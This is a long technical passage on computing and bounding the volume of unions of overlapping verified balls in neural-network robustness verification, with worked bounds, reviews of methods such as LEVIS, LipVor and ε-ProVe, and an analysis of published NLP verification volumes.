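A computer would round the balls' volumes to zero, so a program for Euclidean balls can instead give each ball the weight (rᵢ/r_max)^d, its volume relative to the largest ball's. The program can choose balls at random using only these weights. The logarithm of the estimated volume is the logarithm of the largest ball's volume, plus the logarithm of the sum of the weights, plus the logarithm of the average reciprocal.

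In 784 dimensions, balls slightly smaller than the largest add almost nothing to the union's volume, so a program can remove them before sampling. Even 60,000 balls with radii 3 percent below the largest together add less than three millionths of the total volume.

Rounding can also place a point just outside the ball it was sampled from. If no other ball contains the point, the count is zero and the program divides by zero. The program should therefore always count the original ball without testing it.

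A success probability of 3/4 is too low for most purposes, but repetition raises it quickly. The usual procedure is to run the method several times with fresh random numbers and take the median of the estimates. The median can be off by more than η only if at least half of the runs are. With 11 runs, the probability of this is at most 3.4 percent, and with 97 it is below one in a million. The average would be less reliable, because a single estimate that is far off can change it a lot.

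A sound proof covers every input in its ball, whereas a volume estimated this way has a probability of error. That probability comes from the method's random numbers and holds for any list of balls. An unlucky run makes the region look larger or smaller than it is, but it can't let an unsafe input into the region, because the method never runs the network or changes the proofs. One could report that the network meets its requirement throughout the region, and separately that the region's volume is within 1 percent of a given number, with a one-in-a-million chance that this second statement is false.

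## What can be proved about the volume without sampling?

A volume estimated by sampling always has some probability of being far off. Other methods give bounds that are certain, and several come from probability theory. If one picks a point uniformly at random from a region that contains all the balls, the probability that it lands in the union is proportional to the union's volume. Any bound on the probability that at least one of several events happens therefore also bounds the volume of a union.

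The most practical of these bounds need only the volume of each ball and of each pairwise overlap. The lens formula gives the overlap volumes in any dimension. A set of 60,000 balls has 1.8 billion pairs, and in 784 dimensions, computing the distance between the centers of each pair takes about 1.4 × 10^12 operations in total, or 24 minutes at a billion operations per second.

### Bounds from pairwise overlaps

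The Bonferroni inequalities come from stopping the inclusion–exclusion formula early:

(sum of volumes) − (sum of pairwise overlaps) ≤ vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) ≤ (sum of volumes).

The lower limit holds because the sum of the individual volumes exceeds the volume of the union by at most the total of all pairwise overlaps. With more than three sets, the lower limit can be negative (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017, *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*).

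Hunter (1976) and Worsley (1982) improved the upper limit by subtracting some of the overlaps. Their bound uses a tree, which is a set of n − 1 links that connects all n balls without forming a loop:

vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) ≤ (sum of volumes) − (sum of the overlaps of linked pairs).

For a point that lies in k balls, the links among those balls can't form a loop. There are therefore at most k − 1 links, so the right-hand side still counts the point at least once.

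Every tree gives a valid limit, and the best one has the largest total overlap. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the pairs of balls from the largest overlap to the smallest and links each pair unless the link would close a loop. This finds the best tree, as *Adaptive Inference in Multivariate Nonparametric Regression Models Under Monotonicity* (2020) states, although Yang and colleagues mistakenly call the result sub-optimal. For balls of equal radius, the best tree is the shortest one that links the centres.

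De Caen's lower bound (1997) can't become negative. If Vᵢ is the volume of ball i, then

vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) ≥ the sum over all i of Vᵢ² / (the sum over all j of vol(Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ)),

where the inner sum includes j = i. As in the Karp–Luby–Madras method, each point of a ball counts as 1/k, where k is the number of balls that contain it, so the contributions of all the balls add up to the volume of the union. The average of 1/k over a ball is at least 1 divided by the average of k, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of k over ball i is the inner sum divided by Vᵢ, which gives the formula.

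Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara refine de Caen's bound by using the fact that k is a whole number. If k averages 4.5 over a ball, for example, the average of 1/k is smallest when half the points lie in four balls and half in five. The refined bound is never worse than de Caen's, but Yang and colleagues prove that it is at most 9/8 times as large.

### Three balls and twenty balls

Suppose n balls of volume V in 784 dimensions have centres that are all 0.1r apart. Each pair then shares a fraction s of about 0.16 of a ball's volume, and the formulas simplify to

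- Bonferroni's lower bound: V · (n − n(n−1)s/2)
- de Caen's lower bound: V · n/(1 + (n−1)s)
- the tree bound: V · (n − (n−1)s).

The symmetry of this arrangement also makes it possible to approximate the true volume. All n pieces of the power diagram have the same volume, and in high dimensions the distances of a ball's points from the dividing planes follow almost a normal distribution. This gives

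vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) ≈ nV · ∫ φ(w) · Φ(√2·a − w)^(n−1) dw, with a = δ√(d+2)/(2r),

where δ is the distance between centres, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x.

| | Three balls | Twenty balls |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of volumes | 3V | 20V |
| Tree bound | 2.68V | 16.9V |
| True volume, approximately | 2.59V | 11V |
| De Caen's lower bound | 2.27V | 4.9V |
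| Bonferroni's lower bound | 2.52V | −10.6V |

For three balls, the bounds determine the volume to within a few percent. For twenty, the best upper bound is more than three times the best lower bound. Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara's refinement raises the lower bound by only about 0.3 percent.

No other formula that uses only these volumes and overlaps, and treats the balls as arbitrary sets, could do much better. If twenty sets of volume V share a core of volume 0.16V and are disjoint elsewhere, their union has volume 16.9V. If every point of the union instead lies in four or five of the sets, the volume can be 4.9V with the same pairwise overlaps. Real balls can't be arranged so freely, because the distances between their centres determine the whole configuration, but the proofs of these bounds don't use this fact, so the bounds also hold for cubes.

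Including the triple overlaps in the truncated formula makes the bound worse at first. Each group of three balls shares about 0.07V, and twenty balls form 1,140 groups of three, so stopping after the triples gives an upper limit of about 71V. This is useless because the volumes add up to only 20V. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) derives stronger bounds by using the individual overlaps of larger groups instead of just their totals. For balls, however, each triple overlap requires a two-dimensional integral.

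### Where the pairwise bounds work well

De Caen's bound is useful for long lists of balls that overlap only slightly. For 100,000 equal balls in 784 dimensions with centres at least 0.3r apart, Bonferroni's lower limit is negative, while de Caen's bound guarantees that the union's volume is at least 29 percent of the sum of the balls' volumes.

The two limits can also prove the exact volume when many balls are duplicates. If 999 of 1,000 balls of volume V coincide and the last one is disjoint from them, de Caen's bound gives a lower limit of 999 · V/999 + V = 2V. The tree has 998 links between coinciding balls, so the upper limit is 1,000V − 998V, which is also 2V.

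The tree bound is exact when only linked balls overlap. It is also exact for equal balls whose centres lie on a line, even if every ball overlaps every other, provided that the tree links each ball to the next. Each point in the union then lies in some number k of consecutive balls, which have k − 1 links between them, so the formula counts the point once. For 1,000 equal balls centred on increasingly bright versions of one image, the volume of the union is therefore 1,000 times the volume of one ball, minus the volumes of the 999 overlaps between neighbours.

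### Counting only balls that don't overlap

The simplest lower bound on the union's volume is the total volume of a set of balls that don't overlap, since the union contains all of them. Computing it doesn't require the lens formula. Two cubes with r = 0.05 are disjoint if even one pixel differs by more than 0.1 between the images at their centers.

Finding the best set of disjoint balls is hard in general, so programs usually pick greedily. They take the largest ball, discard every ball that intersects it, and repeat with the rest. By the Vitali covering lemma, the chosen balls have at least 1/3^d of the union's volume in d dimensions. To see why, note that each discarded ball, of radius r, intersects a chosen ball whose radius R is at least r, so all of its points are within R + 2r ≤ 3R of the chosen ball's centre. Tripling the radii of the chosen balls therefore covers the whole union,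 and it multiplies each ball's volume by 3^d.

The guaranteed share of the union's volume is one ninth in the plane. In 784 dimensions it is about 10^-374, which is far too low for any real list of balls. The greedy procedure always picks the largest ball first, and the union of n balls has at most n times that ball's volume, so the procedure always keeps at least 1/n of the union's volume.

A factor of n can still be a large loss. If 100 balls of radius r in 784 dimensions have centres 0.3r apart, they all intersect one another, so a disjoint set contains only one ball and gives a lower bound of V, the volume of one ball. Bonferroni's lower bound for the same balls is 99.88V.

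Kounias's lower bound (1968) combines the two methods by applying Bonferroni's lower bound to whichever subset of the balls gives the largest result. A disjoint subset has no overlaps to subtract, so Kounias's bound is at least as large as the total volume of any disjoint subset. Trying every subset takes exponential time, but a program can add balls one by one, as long as each new ball's volume exceeds its total overlap with those already chosen. For the twenty balls 0.1r apart, this procedure stops at seven balls and gives a lower bound of 3.6V. That is better than the −10.6V from all twenty, but less than de Caen's 4.9V.

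### Moving the centres apart

Another approach is to compare the balls with an arrangement whose volume is easier to calculate. In the 1950s, Poulsen and Kneser independently conjectured that if equal balls move so that no two centres end up closer together, the volume of their union can't decrease. The general form of the Kneser–Poulsen conjecture allows balls of different radii, as long as each ball's radius stays fixed.

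The same claim about the perimeter is false. *The Kneser–Poulsen conjecture for special contractions* (Bezdek and Naszódi, 2017) cites an example by Habicht and Kneser in which the perimeter of a union of equal discs grows as their centres move closer together.

Csikós proved the conjecture in every dimension for continuous motions during which no distance ever decreases. He showed that the union's volume changes at the rate

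the sum over all pairs of (rate of change of the distance between the centres) × (size of the wall between their pieces),

where the pieces come from the power diagram. If no distance is decreasing, no term is negative.

Some rearrangements, however, can't happen in this way. For example, three discs might stay fixed with their centres at the corners of a triangle while the centre of a fourth moves from inside the triangle to far outside it. The fourth centre ends up farther from every corner, but whichever direction it sets out in, it first moves closer to at least one of them. With a third dimension, it could avoid this by rising out of the plane.

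*Pushing disks apart* (Bezdek and Connelly, 2001) proves the conjecture in the plane for discs of any radii. If a rearrangement in d dimensions brings no two centres closer together, it can be done as a continuous motion in 2d dimensions without any distance shrinking along the way. The paper shows that the volume can't decrease if such a motion is possible in d + 2 dimensions. In the plane, 2d and d + 2 are both 4, so the theorem covers every case. In three dimensions, the general motion needs six dimensions and the theorem allows only five, so the proof doesn't carry over.

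Their method also covers up to d + 3 balls in any dimension d, because d + 3 centres span at most d + 2 dimensions throughout the motion. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so the method covers up to 787 balls. Suppose twenty balls of radius r in this space have centres between 0.1r and 0.12r apart. The volume of their union is at least that of twenty balls with centres exactly 0.1r apart, and at most that of twenty balls with centres exactly 0.12r apart. By the normal approximation, these volumes are about 11V and 13.7V. The pairwise bounds are considerably weaker. From the same information, de Caen's bound gives a lower bound of 4.9V, and the tree bound gives an upper bound of 18.2V.

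The conjecture fails for cubes with straight-line distance, because their overlap also depends on the direction of the shift. If the centres of two cubes in 784 dimensions differ by r/28 in every pixel, the union has a volume of almost exactly 2V. If they differ by 1.01r in a single pixel, they are slightly further apart, but the union shrinks to about 1.5V. Bezdek and Naszódi prove a version for cubes, including cubes of different sizes. They show that the union's volume can't decrease if, for every pair of centres, the difference in each coordinate grows or stays the same.

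The conjecture remains open in three or more dimensions for general rearrangements of more than d + 3 balls, according to Bezdek (2026), in *Notes on uniform contractions of congruent balls*. For equal balls, the inequality also holds for 2^d or more balls if every distance between centers in one arrangement is at least as large as every such distance in the other, according to Bezdek, Lángi and Naszódi (2024), in *Selected topics from the theory of intersections of balls*. In three dimensions, this leaves only the case of seven balls. In 784 dimensions, 2^d is about 10^236. Bezdek's new theorem lowers this to about 10^185 if the radius is more than about 0.71 times a value that separates the distances in one arrangement from those in the other, but that is still far more balls than any practical list contains.

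Aishwarya and Li (2026), in *Gaussian Convolution, Internal Energies, and the Kneser-Poulsen Conjecture*, instead blur the set of centres with Gaussian noise and compare how concentrated the resulting densities are. As the noise becomes small, this concentration gives the volume of the union. Their comparison proves the conjecture again in the plane and for continuous motions. For arbitrary rearrangements in higher dimensions, they prove only a weaker comparison, which doesn't settle the conjecture.

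A list of 60,000 balls of equal radius in 784 dimensions is too long for the theorem on d + 3 balls, but one can divide it into groups of up to 785. That is the largest number of points that can all be the same distance apart in that space. Comparing each group with equidistant balls gives a lower and an upper limit on the volume of the group's union. The volume of the whole union is at least the largest lower limit and at most the sum of the upper limits.

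## How has work on neural networks dealt with overlapping verified regions?

Researchers who verify neural networks have rarely calculated the volume of a union of verified balls. Chehade and colleagues build such a union with their method LEVIS, but report only the radii of the balls and pictures of the centres. Other methods either check only whether the balls cover a whole domain or divide the domain into pieces that can't overlap.

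### Growing a verified region ball by ball

A verifier that only returns yes or no needs a binary search to find a radius. LEVIS instead solves one optimisation problem to find the violation closest to a given centre. The distance to that violation is the radius of the largest safe ball around the centre.

This is possible because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The solver has a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, which records whether the neuron is on. Once the solver has fixed all these variables, the remaining constraints are linear.

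For image classifiers, this exact search is slow, so Chehade and colleagues first solve a version without yes-or-no variables. They write each neuron's input as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is almost zero. Ordinary optimisation software can solve this version, and the solution shows which neurons are on or off. The second step needs yes-or-no variables only for neurons where p and q are both zero. Finding a ball took 1.34 seconds on MNIST, compared with 10.48 for the exact search, and 5.96 seconds instead of 17.47 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each. At the MNIST speed, 60,000 balls would take about 22 hours, even though the MNIST network has only 100 hidden neurons.

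The faster search can overestimate the radius. It fixes most neurons as on or off after the first step, so it can miss a closer violation at which some of them switch. Chehade and colleagues measured an optimality gap of 0.004 on MNIST and call it negligible, but it greatly changes the volume. If 0.004 is a relative error in the radius, the volume in 784 dimensions is about 23 times too large. If it is an absolute error, the volume of a cube with a reported radius of 0.07 is about 10^20 times too large.

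Even a correct maximum radius leaves no margin for rounding. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, calculated exact radii for some networks and tested verifiers on cubes with 0.999 times those radii. The cubes were safe, but several verifiers reported violations, mostly because of numerical tolerances. A second verifier might therefore reject a ball that LEVIS has found. Reducing every radius by 1 percent would leave some margin, but in 784 dimensions each ball would keep only 0.04 percent of its volume.

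LEVIS-α, one of two search strategies in LEVIS, looks for one large ball. It finds pairs of violations in opposite directions from the centre, moves the centre to the average of these points and repeats until the radius stops changing. In tests on a power grid, the final radius was three to nine times that of two methods with a fixed centre. The main theorem states that the search converges in any bounded region, but the proof in the appendix covers only convex ones. If a narrow passage connects two parts of the region, the centre may jump back and forth between them.

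LEVIS-β collects many balls. From a ball with centre c and radius r, it picks a direction and finds the first violation b in that direction. Every point between c and b is safe, so any of them can be the next centre. The algorithm first tries the point at distance 0.99r from c. As long as the point lies in a ball already found, the algorithm moves it halfway towards b.

Chehade and colleagues argue that each new centre therefore lies outside the existing union, so the union's volume keeps growing. However, a new centre can still lie inside the union, because the algorithm also stops moving the point when it gets very close to b. The growth can also be tiny, because the new ball can't reach beyond b and each move towards b halves its largest possible radius.

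### How much volume do the LEVIS balls cover?

The first test network takes as input the electricity demand at three points of a small grid and predicts the output of three generators. Each generator must stay within its limits. LEVIS-β found 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 megawatts. The median radius was 0.42 and the mean 3.75.

Chehade and colleagues don't give the volume of the union in the main text or the appendix, but their statistics on the radii bound it. Their balls are cubes, and the largest has a volume of about 105,000. The mean and variance of the radii imply that the volumes of all 52 cubes add up to between 380,000 and 580,000. The volume of the union is therefore between 105,000 and 580,000. The smallest three quarters of the cubes make up less than half a percent of the sum.

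The exact volume would have been easy to calculate. The faces of 52 cubes divide three-dimensional space into at most about 1.1 million bounded boxes, and a computer can check within seconds which of them lie in a cube.

One reason for using cubes was that they leave smaller gaps between neighbours. The other was that they had the largest volume in a comparison of single balls, but the published radii imply the opposite:

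| Shape | Radius | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 16.24 | 34,000 |
| Euclidean ball | 28.12 | 93,000 |
| Octahedron | 47.28 | 141,000 |

The octahedron is the "ball" for distance measured as the sum of all coordinate changes. The radii suggest that the nearest violation occurs when all three demands rise or fall together, the directions in which a cube extends furthest from its center.

This test also may not need a union. The 1,000 data points come from adding 10 percent noise to typical demands of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts. If the noise is at most 10 percent in either direction, a single cube of radius 16.24 around the typical demands would contain every data point. The other balls would matter only for unusual demands.

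On MNIST, the search started from an image of a 7 whose nearest violation was at distance 0.1. Most of the balls it found had radii below 0.07. Chehade and colleagues varied the direction, the starting point and the random numbers, and plotted the centres in two dimensions. They didn't measure the volume of the union or how much of the safe region it covered.

The union may keep growing throughout the search, but most new balls add almost no volume, because a cube of radius 0.05 has about 10^-115 of the volume of a cube of radius 0.07.

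Overlap would hardly affect the total either, at least for sideways steps. LEVIS-β takes these steps to the surface in random directions with normally distributed coordinates, which typically leaves two equal cubes sharing about 10^-46 of their volume. They would share half if the step were along a single axis.

### Do the balls cover the whole domain?

For some requirements, the size of the verified region matters less than whether it has any gaps. A bank may want proof that a better credit history never lowers an applicant's score, whatever the applicant's other data. This holds if the derivative of the score with respect to credit history is positive everywhere. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents LipVor, an algorithm for proving that a function f is positive throughout a domain.

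LipVor obtains its balls from a Lipschitz constant L, without a verifier. L is a number such that the values of f at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. So if f is positive at a point p, it is positive everywhere within distance f(p)/L of p. Polo-Molina and colleagues derive a value for L from the network's weights.

To check for gaps, LipVor constructs a Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point of the domain to the nearest centre. If every ball contains its centre's entire cell, the balls cover the domain. The cells have flat sides, so the point of a cell furthest from its centre is always a corner, and only the corners need to be checked.

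This test can fail even if there is no gap. Suppose the domain is the interval from 0 to 10, with one ball of radius 7 centred at 2 and another of radius 2 centred at 9. Together they cover the interval. But the Voronoi cells meet at 5.5, which is 3.5 away from the second centre, so the second ball doesn't contain its cell.

A power diagram would avoid this problem by moving the boundary to 8.71, so that each ball contains its cell. In general, if any ball covers a point, the ball whose power cell contains that point covers it too. The balls therefore cover the domain exactly when each ball contains the part of its power cell that lies inside the domain.

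If the test fails, LipVor evaluates f at a cell corner that the cell's ball doesn't reach. It usually chooses a cell where f is large at the centre, because the new ball is then likely to be large too. Occasionally it chooses one where f is small at the centre, because a violation is more likely there.

Polo-Molina and colleagues tested LipVor on a network that predicts the temperature of a heated rod from position and time. The temperature should always rise with time. LipVor found a violation of this in the first network after 22 steps. After 700 steps, it had found 36 violations and certified 66.2 percent of the domain. The researchers then trained the network further on these violations, and LipVor certified the whole domain in 581 steps.

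The second network rates job applicants from four test scores, and its rating should never fall when a score rises. LipVor proved this for the entire domain in 423 steps.

LipVor is guaranteed to finish if it counts any value of f below a small positive threshold t as a violation. As long as it finds no violation, every ball has a radius of at least t/L, so each new point is at least t/L away from all earlier ones. Balls of radius t/(2L) around the points therefore don't overlap, and only finitely many fit into a slightly enlarged domain.

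The limit grows rapidly with the dimension. For the applicant network, L is 0.91 and t is 0.1, and every score runs from 0 to 1. With the same values in other dimensions, the formula of Polo-Molina and colleagues gives:

| Dimension d | Maximum number of steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 130 |
| 4 | 34,000 |
| 10 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 784 | more than 10^1676 |

The limit of 34,000 steps is pessimistic, since the four-dimensional case took only 423. But each step also takes more computation in higher dimensions, because the number of corners in a Voronoi diagram can grow as quickly as in a power diagram.

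Larger balls would reduce the number of steps. In power-grid tests by Chehade and colleagues a year later, exact radii were about two to ten times as large as those computed from a Lipschitz constant. But finding an exact radius requires running an optimisation, while LipVor needs only one evaluation of f.

### How many balls does a cover need?

Covering a region in high dimensions takes a large number of balls, however much the method improves. Covering a ball of radius R in d dimensions takes at least (R/r)^d balls of radius r, because their volumes must add up to at least the volume of the large ball.

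There is also an upper limit of (1 + 2R/r)^d, which Troxell and colleagues use to bound the number of linear functions needed to approximate a network inside a ball. To prove it, pick points in the large ball that are more than r apart, and continue until there is no room for another. Every point of the large ball is then within r of a chosen point, so balls of radius r around the chosen points cover it. Balls of radius r/2 around the same points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2. Their number is therefore at most

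((R + r/2)/(r/2))^d = (1 + 2R/r)^d.

For R = 2r, a cover needs between 8 and 125 balls in three dimensions, and between 10^236 and 10^548 in 784 dimensions. Even if R is only 1 percent larger than r, the lower limit in 784 dimensions is about 2,400 balls.

Cubes are worse in this respect. Covering a cube of radius 1.01r with cubes of radius r takes a separate small cube for each of the 2^d corners, because any two corners differ by 2.02r in at least one coordinate and the small cubes are only 2r wide. For an MNIST image, that is about 10^236 cubes.

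Chehade and colleagues say the aim of LEVIS-β is to capture the entire safe region. This is realistic for a network with three inputs, but for MNIST the search can't fill a cube even 1 percent larger than its largest verified cube, unless the larger cube contains very few valid images.

### Cutting the domain into pieces that don't overlap

If the verified pieces can't overlap, the volume of their union is just the sum of their volumes. A program can prevent overlap by starting with a box that contains the whole domain and running a verifier on it. If the box contains both safe and unsafe points, the program cuts it in half and examines each half. This continues until every box is entirely safe, entirely unsafe, or too small to matter.

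This method is slow because each step needs a complete verifier run. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took 234 minutes for a network with only two inputs. The paper also points out that listing all the safe regions of a network is #P-hard.

The ε-ProVe method replaces the verifier with random tests. It evaluates the network at 3,500 random points in each box and counts the box as safe if all of them meet the requirement, or unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the procedure.

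| Network | Inputs | Boxes counted as safe | Safe share according to ε-ProVe | Safe share for comparison | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% (sampled) | 27 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (sampled) | 61 s |

The sampled figures come from testing a million random points in the whole domain, which took 0.6 seconds. Sampling therefore finds the safe share more quickly than ε-ProVe, but ε-ProVe also shows where the safe inputs are.

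Random tests can miss a few violations, so the boxes are not strictly verified. With 99.9 percent probability, at most 0.5 percent of any box's volume is unsafe. Because this guarantee must hold for all boxes at once, 10,000 boxes need about 3,250 test points each, while a single box would need about 1,400. Marzari and colleagues checked 252 boxes of one network with an exact method and found violations in only two, where they filled less than 0.05 percent of each box's volume.

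ε-ProVe's second guarantee is a lower bound on how much of the safe region its boxes cover. If one can divide a safe region in d dimensions into boxes whose sides are at least k times the smallest side length that ε-ProVe allows, its boxes cover at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of the region. For k = 10, this bound is 64 percent in two dimensions, 0.7 percent in 22, and a fraction of about 10^-76 in 784.

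The robot network has 22 inputs, and the boxes covered about 96 percent of its safe region. The theorem doesn't explain this coverage, because it applies only if the smallest possible box has more than 0.5 percent of the domain's volume. In the experiments, ε-ProVe could halve a box up to 18 times, which would leave only 0.0004 percent.

The limit of 18 splits also shows why the method would struggle with images. Eighteen splits can involve at most 18 of the 784 pixels, so every box still contains the full range of values for at least 766 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes.

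Other methods use more flexible pieces. In 2023, Suhas Kotha and colleagues published a method that bounds the set of inputs leading to given outputs. Chehade and colleagues describe the result as a convex region that may also contain unsafe points, so its volume is an upper limit on the volume of the safe region. PREMAP, which Xiyue Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, can also produce a lower limit. It divides the domain and replaces the network in each part with linear functions. The inputs that meet the requirement according to these functions form a polytope, and PREMAP chooses the functions so that the true network also meets the requirement throughout the polytope.

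A few polytopes can follow a slanted boundary that would take many boxes to approximate. But the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard to compute, while the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. Using polytopes therefore moves the difficulty from the overlaps to the individual pieces, and in high dimensions a program has to estimate their volumes by sampling.

### Do verified balls around data points overlap?

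Verified cubes around different MNIST images are unlikely to overlap. Two cubes of radius 0.07 overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.14 (about 35 of the 255 steps from black to white) between their images. Two handwritten 7s normally differ by much more than that wherever a stroke covers a pixel in only one of the images. The sum of the cubes' volumes then equals the volume of their union, unless the collection contains near-duplicates.

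Sentences can be similarly far apart. In a language classifier tested in 2022, verification succeeded up to a radius of 0.001, while the nearest data points were about 0.05 apart. The radius would have to be about 25 times as large for neighbouring balls to touch.

For the power-grid network, by contrast, suppose each of the 1,000 data points had a verified cube of radius 16.24. If the noise is uniform and at most 10 percent in either direction, two of these cubes share on average about 48 percent of their volume. The volumes of all the cubes add up to 34 million, but the cubes fit together into a box with a volume of about 152,000, so the sum would be at least 225 times the volume of their union.

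For image classifiers, substantial overlap mostly results from how people choose the centres. For example, a user might verify many slightly altered versions of one image or search for new centres close to old ones.

### Using overlaps to enlarge a certificate

Overlapping balls can give an input a larger verified radius than its own ball does. If the balls around neighbouring points have the same label as the input's ball and together cover its surface, the network's answer stays the same for some distance beyond that surface. The new radius is the distance from the input to the edge of the union.

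In the plane, three discs of radius r can cover a disc of radius 1.155r if their centres form an equilateral triangle around its centre. The verified radius rises by 15.5 percent. In d dimensions, this takes at least d + 1 neighbouring balls of equal radius, because each covers less than half of the first ball's surface. With d + 1 balls in the corresponding symmetrical arrangement, the radius grows by a factor of

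1/√(1 − 1/d²).

In three dimensions, that is an increase of 6 percent. In 784 dimensions, 785 additional balls increase the radius by less than one part in a million.

A few balls can achieve more in special cases, such as when a larger neighbouring ball contains the whole of the first one. The balls also only need to cover valid images, so any part of the surface with pixel values below 0 or above 1 doesn't matter. In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2022), Cullen and colleagues used neighbouring certificates and the shape of the input space to enlarge the certified radius for more than 80 percent of the images they tested from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, by about 5 percent on average. In 12,288 dimensions, a 5 percent larger radius multiplies the volume of a ball by about 10^260.

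### When each certificate may be wrong

Cullen and colleagues worked with randomized smoothing, where each certificate has a small probability α, commonly 0.001, of being wrong. The method uses a limited number of noisy copies of the input to estimate how often the network would choose the winning label. If p is a lower limit on that frequency that holds with probability 1 − α, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

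The probability that a union of n such balls contains at least one faulty ball is at most nα. With α = 0.001, this bound is 10 percent for 100 balls and 100 percent for 1,000 balls, at which point it is uninformative. If the errors are independent and each has a probability of exactly 0.001, the probability of at least one faulty ball among 1,000 is 63 percent.

If one ball is faulty, the others remain valid, but the computed volume of the union can be wrong. Overestimating p makes a ball too large, and in high dimensions a single oversized ball could account for most of that volume.

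The remedy is a smaller α for each ball. To keep the total probability of error below 1 percent for 60,000 balls, each ball needs an α of about 1.7 × 10^-7. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label, this reduces the certified radius from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. In 784 dimensions, that reduction of about 5 percent makes the ball's volume about 10^19 times smaller. Using 2.3 times as many noisy copies would restore the original radius if they all still received the same label.

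## What does the volume say about how much of a network's behaviour is verified?

Even many verified balls together fill almost none of the space of possible inputs. For MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a cube of radius 0.1 fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^-548, of the input space. Cubes around all 60,000 training images together fill at most about 10^-543 of it.

Better verifiers can't do much to change this, because a useful classifier gives different answers to different images. Two verified cubes with different labels can't overlap, so if both lie inside the input space, at least one of them has sides no longer than 0.5. That cube fills at most 2^-784 of the space, or about 10^-236. To fill half of the space, a single cube would have to cover 99.9 percent of every pixel's range, which would mean the network gives practically every image the same label.

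A region's share of the volume is the probability that a completely random image falls inside it. Such an image looks like television static, which is not what a digit classifier is used to label. The figure of 10^-543 is correct, but it does not measure how likely the region is to contain an image that people actually give the network.

### Cubes around sentences

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured both the volume of their regions and the share of realistic inputs inside them, for classifiers that work on sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 30 in this case, that another network computes from a sentence. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

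Casadio and colleagues' main dataset contains questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot should answer by disclosing that it isn't human, and other sentences that don't call for this answer. They placed a cube around each robot question, and verifiers tried to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the cube as a robot question. A program produced 144,500 reworded versions of the questions by adding typing errors, repeating words, changing verb tenses and so on. They then measured the share of these versions that fell into at least one cube, which they call "generalisability". It is a form of coverage with the reworded sentences as the reference set.

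They also tried boxes with sides of different lengths. For each question, they made several word-level changes and took the smallest box around the results, after rotating the axes to fit the data better. At the other extreme, they used one large box around all the robot questions and trimmed it to exclude the other sentences.

| Regions | Total volume as a share of the embedding region | Reworded sentences inside | Regions verified | Regions verified after robust training |
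|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, r = 0.005 | 5 × 10^-53 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 98.22% |
| Cubes, r = 0.05 | 5 × 10^-23 | 38.47% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| Boxes around word changes | 6 × 10^-23 | 47.67% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| One large box | 10^-6 | 50.91% | 0% | 0% |

The embedding region is the smallest box that contains all the sentences in the dataset. The verified shares in the first and last rows come from ERAN, a verifier that can fail to prove true claims. Those in the middle rows come from Marabou, which is more precise. Robust training trains the classifier on the worst points found inside such regions. The last column gives the best result for each type of region.

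The cubes of radius 0.05 contain more than a third of the reworded sentences but have a negligible volume. Each cube is 0.1 wide, while a cube with the same volume as the embedding region would be 0.72 wide. The small cube is about 14 percent as wide, so in 30 dimensions it has about 0.14^30, or 10^-26, of the region's volume. The sentences are also far from evenly spread. The large box has about 10^16 times the total volume of the word-change boxes but contains only three percentage points more of the reworded sentences.

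### Are the published volumes sums or unions?

The published volumes add up the cubes without correcting for overlap. A cube of radius 0.05 has volume 0.1^30, or 10^-30, and the total for the robot questions is 2.89 × 10^-27, exactly 2,890 times as much. For a second dataset of medical questions, the total is 9.89 × 10^-28, or 989 cubes. The volume of a union of overlapping cubes would be unlikely to equal a whole number of cubes both times. The totals are therefore upper bounds on the volume of the union.

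The number 2,890 is lower than the 3,400 cubes the paper lists for the robot questions. It is 85 percent of 3,400, so it is probably the number of questions in the training set. The 144,500 reworded sentences would then be exactly 50 per question.

Overlap doesn't affect the conclusion. The union is at least as large as one cube, so it fills between 1.6 × 10^-26 and 4.7 × 10^-23 of the embedding region. The second figure appears in a column labelled as a percentage, but it is a fraction, calculated by dividing 2.89 × 10^-27 by the region's volume of 6.14 × 10^-5. As a percentage, it would be 4.7 × 10^-21.

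Much larger mistakes can go unnoticed when all the numbers are this small. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same robot questions, used 384-dimensional embeddings and gave the volume of its verified cubes of radius 0.001 as 1.02 × 10^-1149. This is exactly 1,020 times 0.001^384, so the calculation apparently used the radius instead of the side length, 0.002. The correct total for 1,020 cubes is about 4 × 10^-1034, more than 10^115 times as large.

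### Containing a sentence is not the same as verifying it

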